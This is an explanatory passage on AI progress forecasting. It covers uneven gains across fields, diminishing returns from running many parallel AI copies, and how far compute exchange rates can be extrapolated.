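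AI ability may also grow unevenly across fields. Today's models learn largely from human work, and going far beyond it requires better training material. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* predicts that this will be much easier in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, than in geology or urban planning, where progress may depend on new experiments and data.

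Extra copies bring diminishing returns too. With Greenblatt's penalty for parallel work, 1,000 times as many copies provide only about 45 times as much useful labour. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that such limits could delay a technological singularity even after AI research is automated.

Forethought notes that the value of some algorithms depends on scale, so the exchange rate may also not hold outside the range where it was measured. The IQ scores from 2024 to 2026 cover just under three orders of magnitude of effective compute, and all of the scores are within the human range.
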